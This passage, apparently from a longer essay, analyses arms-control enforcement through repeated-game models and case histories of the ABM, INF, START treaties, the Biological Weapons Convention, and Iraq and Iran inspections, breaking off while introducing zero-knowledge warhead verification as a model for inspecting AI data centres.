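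Some theorists doubt that forgiveness is so easy to arrange. Farrell and Maskin describe a model by Asheim in which either player can insist at any time on returning to the original agreement. If one player agrees to cancel a punishment, the other may then cheat, invoke the old agreement and escape punishment. If governments fear this, some punishments that hurt both sides may still be credible.

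Penance could also expose a violator to permanent defeat, because the violator would have to stay under the cap while the victim armed. A violator facing that risk would probably refuse, however patient it was.

### Treaties with many members

Punishment hurts the punishers more as a treaty grows. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) extends the penance strategy to any number of countries. In the simplest version of the model, a country that cooperates gives up c and provides a benefit b to every country, including itself. Since c is greater than b, no country would cooperate alone.

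If one of N countries cheats, the others stop cooperating while it does penance. Each of them then gets b, from the violator's efforts. If they all forgave the violation and went on cooperating, each would get bN − c. They will punish only if b is at least as large as that, so full cooperation survives renegotiation only if

N ≤ 1 + c/b.

If the benefit is 3 and the cost is 4, two countries can sustain full cooperation, because each would get 3 from punishing and only 2 from forgiving. Full cooperation fails with five countries, because each would get 11 from forgiving. If the benefit is 1 and the cost is 149, as many as 150 countries can cooperate fully, but each gains only 1, since it receives 150 and contributes 149. The treaty holds because its members gain so little from it that they give up little by suspending it.

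Barrett's other model assumes that countries always obey treaties they have signed, but are free not to sign. With five countries, a benefit of 3 and a cost of 4, two countries sign. They get 2 each and the three outsiders get 6 each, although each country would get 11 if all five signed. A third country would get only 5 by signing, so it stays out. An AI that made promises binding by guaranteeing compliance would not solve this problem, because it would give outsiders no reason to join.

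Barrett had reached similar conclusions in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). According to Eichner and Pethig's *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* (2013), in the basic model that grew out of this work, no more than three countries sign an agreement unless emissions can fall to zero or below.

Governments can get more states to join an agreement by asking less of them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, whom Barrett cites, argued that states comply with most treaties because they avoid agreements deep enough to need serious enforcement. Fearon was less sure that enforcement was the main obstacle. If it were, he reasoned, leaders should be unhappy about the benefits they were missing and look for ways to improve enforcement, and he did not think this was mainly what happened in arms control in the 1950s.

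Barrett assumes that all countries are alike and that none can exclude another from the benefits of cooperation. Real treaties can sometimes change those conditions. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances restricts trade between members and non-members, and nearly every country joined it. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such penalty for staying out. The models also give more reason for hope about an agreement between two AGI powers than about one that every country capable of building AGI must join.

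### A punishment nobody can cancel

Parties who would otherwise call off the punishment could hand it to an AI that they cannot stop. In the two-state example, an automatic permanent arms race would bring the required discount factor back down to 1/2, because A could no longer expect forgiveness.

Permanent punishment does more harm when false alarms are more frequent. Suppose, as before, that the discount factor is 0.9 and that a shared alarm goes off in 5% of the years in which neither state cheats. If the first alarm starts a permanent race, two compliant states have a 40% chance of entering one within ten years. Their average payoff is about 2.38 a year, compared with 2.84 if each race ends after two years. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, the chance of a permanent race within ten years rises to 89%, and the average payoff falls to 1.71. The states would therefore do better to automate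 the shortest punishment that deters cheating.

A severe penalty could do more harm than the treaty does good, even if false alarms are rare. Each state's payoff is 2 a year higher if they keep the cap than if they race. If the penalty were a war that lowered each state's payoff by 1,000, an average of one false alarm every 500 years would cancel that benefit.

The states could let themselves cancel a punishment when they agree that the alarm was false. But both would also gain by calling the alarm false after a real violation, and A would expect them to do so. The exception would be safe only if someone else judged the evidence.

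Penance reduces the harm from mistaken punishment, provided the alarm can identify the violator. A year of penance imposed in error lowers the suspect's payoff by 3 and raises the other state's by 2, for a joint loss of 1. A mistaken year of racing produces a joint loss of 4. The accuser also wants penance to go ahead, so no machine is needed to make it punish. However, this gives a government a reason to fabricate evidence, since a successful accusation raises its payoff from 3 to 5. An inspector that neither state could manipulate would therefore be more useful here than unstoppable enforcement.

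Automatic punishment would not settle the terms either, because it could enforce the treaty that gives A 4 and B 1.5 as reliably as the equal one. By Fearon's argument, the longer both states expected the system to last, the more reason each would have to hold out for better terms before switching it on.

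## American and Russian missile treaties: whether better inspection made them last

If agreements fail because parties cheat in secret, treaties should last longer as the parties get better at catching cheating. The missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, are a rough test of this. Over four decades, the two sides went from watching each other's missiles from orbit to opening individual missiles and counting the warheads inside.

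### Watching from orbit

In May 1972 the two governments signed two agreements. The SALT I (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against such missiles, and a later amendment restricted each side to one site with 100 interceptors. A state with a good enough defence might strike first and survive the reply, so limiting defences protected each side's ability to retaliate.

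Neither of the 1972 agreements let one side's inspectors onto the other's territory. Each government relied on national technical means, the treaties' term for a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors, and promised not to interfere with the other side's sensors or deliberately hide weapons from them. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has but not how many warheads each missile carries, so the agreements capped launchers, while both sides went on adding warheads.

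Satellites were good enough for detecting large fixed objects. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outward, because one in the interior could help guide a missile defence. The Soviet government claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space. It admitted the violation only in 1989, after the United States had refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons until the radar came down. The radar never operated, so the six-year delay did the United States little harm.

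The ABM Treaty ended in June 2002, when the United States withdrew after giving the required six months' notice. The United States left because the treaty forbade the defences it wanted to build against missiles from smaller states such as North Korea. The Bush administration did not base its decision on any Russian violation, and better inspection would not have given it a reason to stay.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

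The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A total ban is easier to check than a limit, because an inspector who finds even one such missile has found a violation.

Each side declared the number and location of its missiles and launchers, and updated the figures every six months. Inspectors checked the first declarations on the ground, watched the missiles being destroyed, and confirmed that the bases had closed. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Each side could also make surprise visits to listed sites, up to 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all.

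The plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, was harder to monitor because it had made the banned SS-20 missile and still made the permitted SS-25, whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's from outside. American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant and checked everything leaving it that was large enough to hold a banned missile, a method called portal monitoring. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah.

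The ban had no end date, but the treaty provided for only 13 years of inspections, which ended on schedule in May 2001. Russia began flight-testing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, later that decade. American intelligence concluded that Russia had first fired it from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher over shorter distances. The treaty allowed long flights from fixed test launchers for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, so the two sets of tests together could look like a permitted programme.

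The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and named the missile in 2017. Russia said the missile's range was 480 kilometres and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The treaty's Special Verification Commission, a joint body for such disputes, met twice about the missile but settled nothing. Governments used the commission only a handful of times, and most discussions took place between senior officials (Budlong 2021, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*). The Deep Cuts Commission's *Future formats of nuclear arms control* judges the Special Verification Commission ineffective against non-compliance.

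The Trump administration withdrew in August 2019, citing the violation (Congressional Research Service, *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, 2020). Some American officials also wanted to be free to match China, which had never joined the treaty and had many missiles in the banned range.

It is unclear whether longer inspections would have saved the treaty. They might not even have found the 9M729 missile sooner, because inspectors could visit only listed sites and the missile did not come from Votkinsk. But they could have kept both sides in the habit of settling questions with evidence they had both seen. In the terms of the repeated game, the United States had a good private signal of the violation but a poor public one. American intelligence convinced the American government, but the government would not reveal much of how it knew, and the NATO allies did not jointly endorse the finding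 until December 2018.

The available punishment was also weak, because threatening to end a treaty does little to deter a government that has doubts about keeping it. Putin had complained in 2007 that the treaty banned Russia from having missiles that its neighbours were building. Over a decade after the tests began, Russia still had its missile, and the United States was no longer bound by the treaty either.

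### Counting warheads

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, START I, let inspectors regularly visit bases for long-range weapons and monitor what left the missile factory at Votkinsk. It ran for its full 15 years, from 1994 to 2009. Its replacement, New START, took effect in 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

Inspection under New START was weaker than under START I in some ways and stronger in another. New START had no portal monitoring, and the Deep Cuts Commission notes that it allowed fewer inspections than START I and covered less. But it checked the number of warheads, an important measure, more directly. START I generally counted each type of missile as carrying a fixed number of warheads, whereas New START counted the warheads actually on each missile.

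The system worked like an audit. Twice a year each side gave the other a list of its forces. Every missile and bomber had a unique serial number that inspectors could check against the list, and the two sides notified each other when weapons moved or changed status. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, by Straight Arrow News' count, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. On arriving at a missile base, inspectors learned how many warheads each missile was supposed to carry and chose one missile to check. The hosts opened it, keeping the warheads covered to hide their design, and the inspectors counted them.

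If a fifth of one side's missiles carried more warheads than declared, ten random checks in a year would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 2% were overloaded, the chance would be about 18%. These figures treat the whole force as a single pool, which simplifies the real procedure. Inspection was therefore likely to expose large-scale cheating within a year. A small excess could go unnoticed for longer, but it would also matter less.

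By early 2023 the two sides had held 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. But no inspector had visited since March 2020, when both sides paused inspections because of the pandemic. The visits never resumed, and in February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said Russia could not allow American inspections of its nuclear sites, citing the West's conduct over Ukraine (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). He complained that NATO had helped Ukraine attack bomber bases that the Americans now wanted to inspect. The next month, Russia also stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces (Isachenkov, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*, 2023). The United States then withheld its own data.

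An AI inspector that could not leak information might have eased Putin's stated worry about the bases. It would not have affected the war, which gave both governments reasons to refuse almost any cooperation with each other.

Yet Russia said that it would stay within the numerical limits, and as far as outsiders could tell, it nearly did. American officials assessed that Russia had probably not gone far above the limits in 2024, according to Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms*, but they could not be certain without inspections. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes the official view that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number during portions of 2024".

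### After 5 February 2026

New START allowed only one five-year extension, which the two governments used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the central limits for another year, without verification. Trump called it a good idea, but Washington never formally answered, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without a binding cap for the first time in more than fifty years.

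Washington's public objections were mainly about scope. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted China included, and Thomas DiNanno, the undersecretary for arms control, complained that New START had left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. China refuses to negotiate cuts while its arsenal is so much smaller than the American and Russian ones, though it has grown from 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, according to the Los Angeles Times. Russia wants the British and French arsenals taken into account. These are disputes over terms, like those Fearon blamed for delaying SALT I, and China's growth is also shifting the balance of power, which Powell found so damaging to bargains.

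Both countries may keep to the limits voluntarily for now. Six days after the expiry, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect them for as long as the United States did. SALT II, which the two sides signed in 1979 but never brought into force, is a precedent. Both said they would observe its limits anyway, but the United States deliberately exceeded them in 1986. Such restraint rests on incentives alone, and each side now has to judge the other's warhead numbers from a distance. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that losing the shared data and the treaty's consultative commission encourages each side to plan for the worst.

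American diplomats met Russian and Chinese officials separately in Geneva in late February to discuss a wider treaty, but negotiations on a replacement had not begun by the end of September. The Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

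### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where Russia has a veto, as the Soviet Union did.

The Soviet Union helped launch the Biological Weapons Convention, then expanded the programme it had just promised to give up. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its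 senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

None of the missile treaties suffered a failure of detection on this scale. A biological weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory, and satellites do little to distinguish them. But governments also lacked the will to change the arrangement once they knew. British and American visits to Russian sites gradually ended in the 1990s, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement to add inspections to the convention, partly because it wanted to protect its own commercial and defence secrets. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) notes that American reports still raise concerns about Russian compliance.

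Even so, the convention remains in force, with nearly 190 members, partly because few of them would gain anything by leaving. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, and did not want them back after discovering that Russia had cheated. By contrast, an American government that discovered a banned Russian missile might see some use in building its own.

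| Treaty | In force | How the parties checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM | 1972–2002 | Satellites | The United States left to build defences |
| INF | 1988–2019 | Inspectors until 2001, then remote sensors and intelligence | The United States left over a violation it had detected |
| START I | 1994–2009 | Inspectors and satellites | Expired; New START followed |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Inspectors until 2020, then remote sensors and intelligence | Expired without a successor |
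| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | Members' own intelligence | Still in force |

None of the four missile treaties ended because one side had secretly cheated and gained the upper hand. The Strategist's *Weakening nuclear arms control increases risks of crisis escalation* attributes their collapse to states choosing to leave a system that still worked. That explanation fits the other three well enough but is a little too simple for the INF Treaty, where the parties never agreed on what had happened.

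### What the statistics can show

Budlong compared 29 arms-control agreements that had entered into force, and counted an agreement as long-lived if it lasted more than 24 years. Seventeen of the 29 had no verification. Budlong looked for combinations of features associated with long life, and the absence of verification was one of them.

Budlong does not conclude that inspection shortens treaties, and it would be rash to do so. The method records only whether an agreement has verification, so a satellite clause counts the same as a resident inspection team. Agreements too young to have lasted 24 years count as short, and those with a successor count as still in force. The unverified group also includes the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, voluntary clubs that coordinate export controls and are much easier to keep going than a cap on a rival's missiles.

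A deeper problem is that governments don't hand out inspections at random. Moheb (2021), in *21st Century Trust Issues*, cites the arms-control scholar Ola Dahlman for the point that parties need less verification the more they trust each other. Most of the verified agreements in Budlong's data are between the United States and Russia, which had the most reason to fear each other and to walk away. Suppose that inspection raises a treaty's chance of lasting 25 years from 30% to 50% between enemies, and that friendly states keep 80% of their treaties that long without it. If only the enemies use inspection, half of the verified treaties will survive and four-fifths of the unverified ones, although inspection helped wherever anyone tried it. (Those percentages are invented.)

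Governments also choose how long a treaty is meant to last. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* found, in a random sample of international agreements, that states are more likely to set an end date when the future is more uncertain. New START expired partly because the United States and Russia agreed to an end date in 2010. Its 15 years therefore can't be compared directly with the biological convention's half-century, since the two treaties weren't meant to last equally long.

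It is fairer to compare a single treaty before and after its inspections stopped, which is possible in two cases. Russia tested a banned missile within a decade of the last INF inspection, but under New START it stayed at or near the warhead limit for almost six years without inspectors. Russia wanted intermediate-range missiles, whereas a race in long-range warheads would have been expensive and the United States had plenty in storage that it could deploy. Two cases can't settle the matter, but they suggest that inspection mattered less than whether cheating was worthwhile.

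The evidence on compliance is thin but more favourable to inspection. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the verification systems of the INF Treaty, START I and New START, which detected the few known attempts at serious violation. That record would not include violations nobody discovered. Budlong cites a less favourable result by Andrew Reddie, who found a substantial risk of non-compliance both in agreements with no verification and in those with the strictest kind, which let inspectors demand access to suspect sites. This may be the selection problem again, since parties insist on such access when they already expect cheating.

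Better inspection can improve compliance without making a treaty last longer, because it only makes secret cheating riskier. It does not stop a state from openly giving notice and leaving, as the United States did in 2002, or announcing a suspension, as Russia did in 2023. In the repeated game both would count as defections, and only the other side's response could leave the defecting state worse off. Very good inspection might even lead a dissatisfied government to leave, because it could no longer stay in and cheat a little.

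Baker argues from the same record that, with preparation, verifying rules on AI training could become no harder than the nuclear verification tasks states have already managed. Baker sets aside other reasons an AI treaty might fail, but these missile treaties broke down mostly for those other reasons.

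## Iraq and Iran: when verified compliance did not save the bargain

The missile treaties bound two states of roughly equal strength, and most of them limited both sides alike. Iraq and Iran had to admit international inspectors, while the United States, their strongest adversary, gave up no weapons in return. Iraq got rid of its banned weapons but could not convince the American government that it had. Iran convinced the inspectors that it was complying with its 2015 nuclear deal, but the United States withdrew anyway.

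### What the inspectors found in Iraq

After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range over 150 kilometres. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) ran the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. The Council linked the lifting of economic sanctions to Iraq's disarmament. As the Arms Control Association explains, it also put the burden of proof on Iraq and held the option of force in reserve.

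The inspectors formally had the right to go anywhere in Iraq without notice, including undeclared sites. They could also question staff, copy records, take aerial photographs and send samples abroad for analysis. Between 1991 and 1994 they supervised the destruction of 22,000 filled chemical munitions, more than 16,000 empty ones and 690 tons of chemical agent, according to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006). (UNMOVIC, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, replaced UNSCOM in 1999.) The IAEA dismantled a nuclear weapons programme that its inspectors had missed before the war. Baker notes that this earlier failure led governments to strengthen nuclear inspections generally.

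Iraq hid whatever it could from the inspectors. It claimed to have done only laboratory research on the nerve agent VX, then admitted in 1996 that it had made 3.9 tons. It denied having had a biological weapons programme until 1995, when the evidence became overwhelming. That August, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of his weapons industries, defected to Jordan, and Iraq handed over a large archive it had kept from the inspectors.

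Inspections seem to have deterred Iraq's banned weapons work as well as exposing it. Iraq worked secretly on banned missiles in 1992 and 1993, stopped when full monitoring began, and started again only between 1999 and 2002, when no UN inspectors were in the country. UNMOVIC drew this conclusion about its own system, but Kamel and other senior Iraqis also told interviewers that the inspections had been a deterrent.

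### Why Iraq could not prove that nothing remained

In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of its weapons, along with the records showing how many it had. UNSCOM called this the biggest problem for verification because it affected every type of weapon. Iraq made verification harder still by coaching its staff for six years to give inspectors a false account of what had happened to some missile launchers.

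Against that background, finding nothing proved little. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that Iraq has hidden weapons, and inspectors then search and find none. If the inspectors had an 80% chance of finding any hidden weapons, the government's estimate should fall to about 17%. If Iraq hides things so well that they had only a 20% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 44%. American intelligence agencies reasoned in much this way. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), the agencies' 2002 conclusion that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons rested almost entirely on presumption, because Iraq was so good at concealment that they did not expect much direct evidence.

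Iraq also had reason to doubt that full disclosure would be rewarded. It refused long-term monitoring until November 1993 because, the Iraq Survey Group found, it equated the presence of inspectors with continued sanctions. In 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright publicly rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* describes mistrust on both sides and warns that asking a country to prove a negative leads to "unending inspections".

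UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. UN inspections for banned weapons did not resume until 27 November 2002, under UNMOVIC. By then the United States was threatening to invade. On 7 March 2003 Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months. The head of the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The invasion began on 20 March.

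The Iraq Survey Group, a mainly American team, then searched the occupied country until September 2004 with access that no government had allowed UN inspectors. It found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although Saddam hoped to resume them once sanctions ended. UN inspections had largely disarmed Iraq, but The Foreign Service Journal (2010) observes that nobody outside Iraq had believed it.

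### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq could have satisfied the United States by accepting inspectors everywhere and permanently, but that this would have endangered Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated UNSCOM's teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected Saddam himself. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss the risk that the inspectors' requests posed to the regime. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites where inspections posed this risk.

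Inspections thorough enough to show compliance may also reveal weaknesses that the other side can exploit. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. In their model, State A wants to stop State B from arming. In each period, B can secretly work on a weapon at cost k, and succeeds with probability λ. If the work has not yet succeeded, A detects it with probability τ, which is higher if B admits inspectors.

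A deal spares both states the costs of arming and war. Let S be the surplus, meaning what remains of all future benefits after each side has what it would get if the deal collapsed. A can offer B at most this surplus as a reward for complying. Let N be what B could secure with the weapon, and C what it would get if the deal collapsed before it had one. B will not cheat in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − C) − k.

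The right side is B's expected gain from cheating. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance that B loses it, either because A detects the work or because B succeeds and the weapon becomes known. So A needs some minimum chance of detecting cheating.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 a month and all future benefits are worth 100 to the two states together. (These numbers are illustrative, not Coe and Vaynman's.) If the deal collapsed, A would attack, leaving A with 70 and B with 25, so the surplus is 5. The weapon would raise B's 25 to 70. If a month's secret work reduces B's benefits by 0.1 and has a 5% chance of success, A must detect the work at least 40% of the time. If the chance of success is 10%, A must detect the work at least 87% of the time.

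The second condition keeps the deal safe for B. Inspections may show A where to strike, which raises W, the value to A of attacking B while B is open to inspection. B's alternative is to expel the inspectors and start arming. The deal can survive only if these two alternatives together are worth no more than the whole:

1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

The 1 is the benefit the two states share in the current month, before either can act. In the example with a 5% chance of success, the condition fails once W exceeds about 72.9. If inspectors could not reach a 40% detection rate without raising the value of an attack from 70 to 73, no level of inspection would satisfy both states, because B would be tempted to cheat if inspectors had less access and A would be tempted to attack if they had more.

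Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections reveal nothing of military value, some level of inspection will always support a deal. But they assume that B is unlikely to succeed within a single period, so A has time to react. In the example, if a month's work had more than about an 11% chance of success, even certain detection would come too late to deter B. An inspector that leaked nothing would remove the trade-off but would not give A more time to react.

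The trade-off helps explain which agreements states reach. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them. Limits on armies and aircraft needed inspectors, since a civilian aircraft factory could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. American and Soviet negotiators agreed to inspections under the INF Treaty only after finding procedures that exposed less.

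The Iraqi evidence is suggestive but fits the model imperfectly. UNMOVIC lists several other possible reasons for Iraq's concealment, including the wish to save equipment, shield foreign suppliers and perhaps resume banned work, and says it is unclear which mattered most. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the 2003 war would have been avoided without the trade-off, which is harder to accept. Inspectors entered Saddam's palaces in the winter before the invasion, and the United States attacked before they could finish. Proof that Saddam had disarmed might not have satisfied an American government that wanted him gone.

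### What the 2015 deal with Iran allowed inspectors to see

In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The deal mainly limited enrichment, which increases the share of the uranium isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and bombs need about 90%. For 15 years Iran would enrich to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched material, in the form of uranium hexafluoride. Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, but for ten years it would enrich with only 5,060 of the older ones. In return, the other governments and the UN would lift their nuclear sanctions.

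Negotiators measured these limits by breakout time, here meaning the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials estimated this at two or three months before the deal and at least a year under it. Making the uranium into a working weapon would have taken longer.

The IAEA installed electronic seals and instruments that continuously measured enrichment levels, and its inspectors could visit the main enrichment plant at Natanz daily. It was also to monitor centrifuge production for 20 years and uranium mining and milling for 25. To supply a secret enrichment plant, Iran would have had to evade monitoring at several points or obtain uranium and centrifuges elsewhere.

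If the IAEA suspected undeclared activity somewhere else, it could ask for an explanation and then for access. Iran and the agency had 14 days to agree on terms. If they failed, a commission of the deal's eight participants (the seven governments and the European Union) had seven days to decide what Iran should do, and five votes were enough. Iran then had three days to comply. The full 24 days would have been only a small part of a one-year breakout time, and traces of uranium are hard to remove. Evidence of research on a bomb's explosives would have been easier to remove in that time.

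Coe and Vaynman's theory fits this design fairly well. The deal provided thorough, routine monitoring of civilian nuclear sites, where inspectors would learn little else of military value. It did not extend this monitoring to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Easy access to those bases could have given the United States targets for a future attack. Coe and Vaynman argue that critics who demanded complete transparency were asking for a deal that Iran might never have accepted.

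### Compliance, then American withdrawal

From January 2016 the IAEA regularly reported that Iran was within the main limits. Iran twice slightly exceeded the 130-tonne ceiling on heavy water, a material used in some reactors, and sent the excess abroad. The Trump administration itself certified to Congress in April and July 2017 that Iran was complying.

On 8 May 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal. He objected that important limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. The withdrawal did not depend on any IAEA finding that Iran had broken the limits.

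Better inspection of Iran could not have prevented the American withdrawal, because the United States was not the party under inspection. Iran had removed centrifuges and shipped out uranium, while American sanctions relief depended on presidents continuing to sign waivers. A formal treaty might have made withdrawal politically harder, but an American president had already left the ABM Treaty on six months' notice. Coe and Vaynman's model cannot represent the change in American aims that followed an election, because it treats each state as a single player with fixed aims.

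The European governments wanted to keep the bargain but could not replace what Iran had lost. American sanctions also threatened foreign firms that did business with Iran, and most large European companies chose the American market. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then exceeded them in stages. It passed the limits on stockpile size and enrichment level in July 2019, reached 20% enrichment in January 2021 and reached 60% that April. It stopped the deal's additional monitoring in February 2021 and removed many of the IAEA's cameras in 2022. Iran could punish the American withdrawal only by giving up its own compliance, which also meant losing much of the evidence that had made the deal credible.

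### A sanction that no single veto could stop

The negotiators had tried to make punishment nearly automatic. Normally, any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto new sanctions, and Russia or China might have protected Iran. The 2015 deal therefore let any participant notify the Council that Iran was significantly failing to keep its commitments. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Under this mechanism, called snapback, one permanent member could bring back the sanctions and no other could stop it.

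Snapback still required a participant in the deal to start it. The United States tried in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Nearly all the other Security Council members replied that it was no longer a participant and had no right to do so, and the Council took no action. Britain, France and Germany did have that right, and Iran had openly exceeded the deal's limits since 2019. They started the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 but waited more than five years to take the matter to the Council. Using snapback would have destroyed the deal they were trying to revive, so they had a reason to forgive Iran even though no veto could have blocked them.

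They used it on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the option expired. By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Israel attacked on 13 June, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its separate obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States joined on 22 June. In September the Council failed to pass a resolution that would have kept the sanctions relief, and the UN sanctions returned at the end of the month. Russia and China refused to recognize them. The reversed vote could restore the legal obligation to impose sanctions, but each government still had to decide whether to carry them out.

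### Inspection after the strikes

Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025. The United States and Israel began another war against Iran on 28 February 2026, and reports differ on how badly the war has damaged the nuclear sites. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September for failing to meet its nuclear obligations. In November the agency reported that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material out of weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency's inability to verify this is not evidence that Iran is building a bomb.

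The main uncertainty is what happened to Iran's stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which the IAEA estimated at 440.9 kilograms when the bombing began. With further enrichment, it could be enough for up to ten weapons, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). On 28 October the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said it had seen no attempt to rebuild the damaged plants. Outside observers can watch for construction without Iran's help, but they are much less likely to find uranium that Iran could move by road. The IAEA also does not know the exact location of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the attacks prevented the visit (Libnanews' *Iran* (2026)).

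Iran now makes the transparency-security argument openly. In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, it said there was no solid guarantee that information from inspections "would not be used for further attacks". It noted that the United States sits on the IAEA's board and would learn what the inspectors found. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling, and it may well have something to hide. But the uranium's location would help anyone planning another strike, so even a government with nothing else to hide would hesitate to reveal it. An inspector that could confirm the size of the stock without disclosing its location would meet that objection, if Iran trusted it not to leak.

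## Inspecting AI data centres without exposing secrets

Iran complains that inspectors would reveal more to its enemies than whether it is keeping the rules. Physicists have found a way to avoid a similar problem when inspecting nuclear warheads, and researchers are now looking for one for AI data centres.

### Proving that a warhead is real

New START inspectors counted covered warheads without testing whether each one was real. This was good enough for a cap, since a state gains nothing by counting a dummy against its limit. But if a treaty required states to destroy warheads, a state could hand over dummies and keep the real ones. Inspectors could expose the dummies by X-raying every object, but they would also learn how the real warheads were designed.

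Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A zero-knowledge proof, an idea from cryptography, convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In this protocol, the claim is that an object due for destruction matches a warhead that the inspectors already believe is real, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile.

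A machine fires neutrons through each object at a set of detectors. Dense parts stop more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads each detector with enough counts that a real warhead would bring every detector to the same total. The numbers below are invented and use a target of 1,000.

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
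|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded beforehand | 600 | 850 | 300 |
| Added by a real warhead | 400 | 150 | 700 |
| Total for a real warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Added by a dummy | 400 | 500 | 700 |
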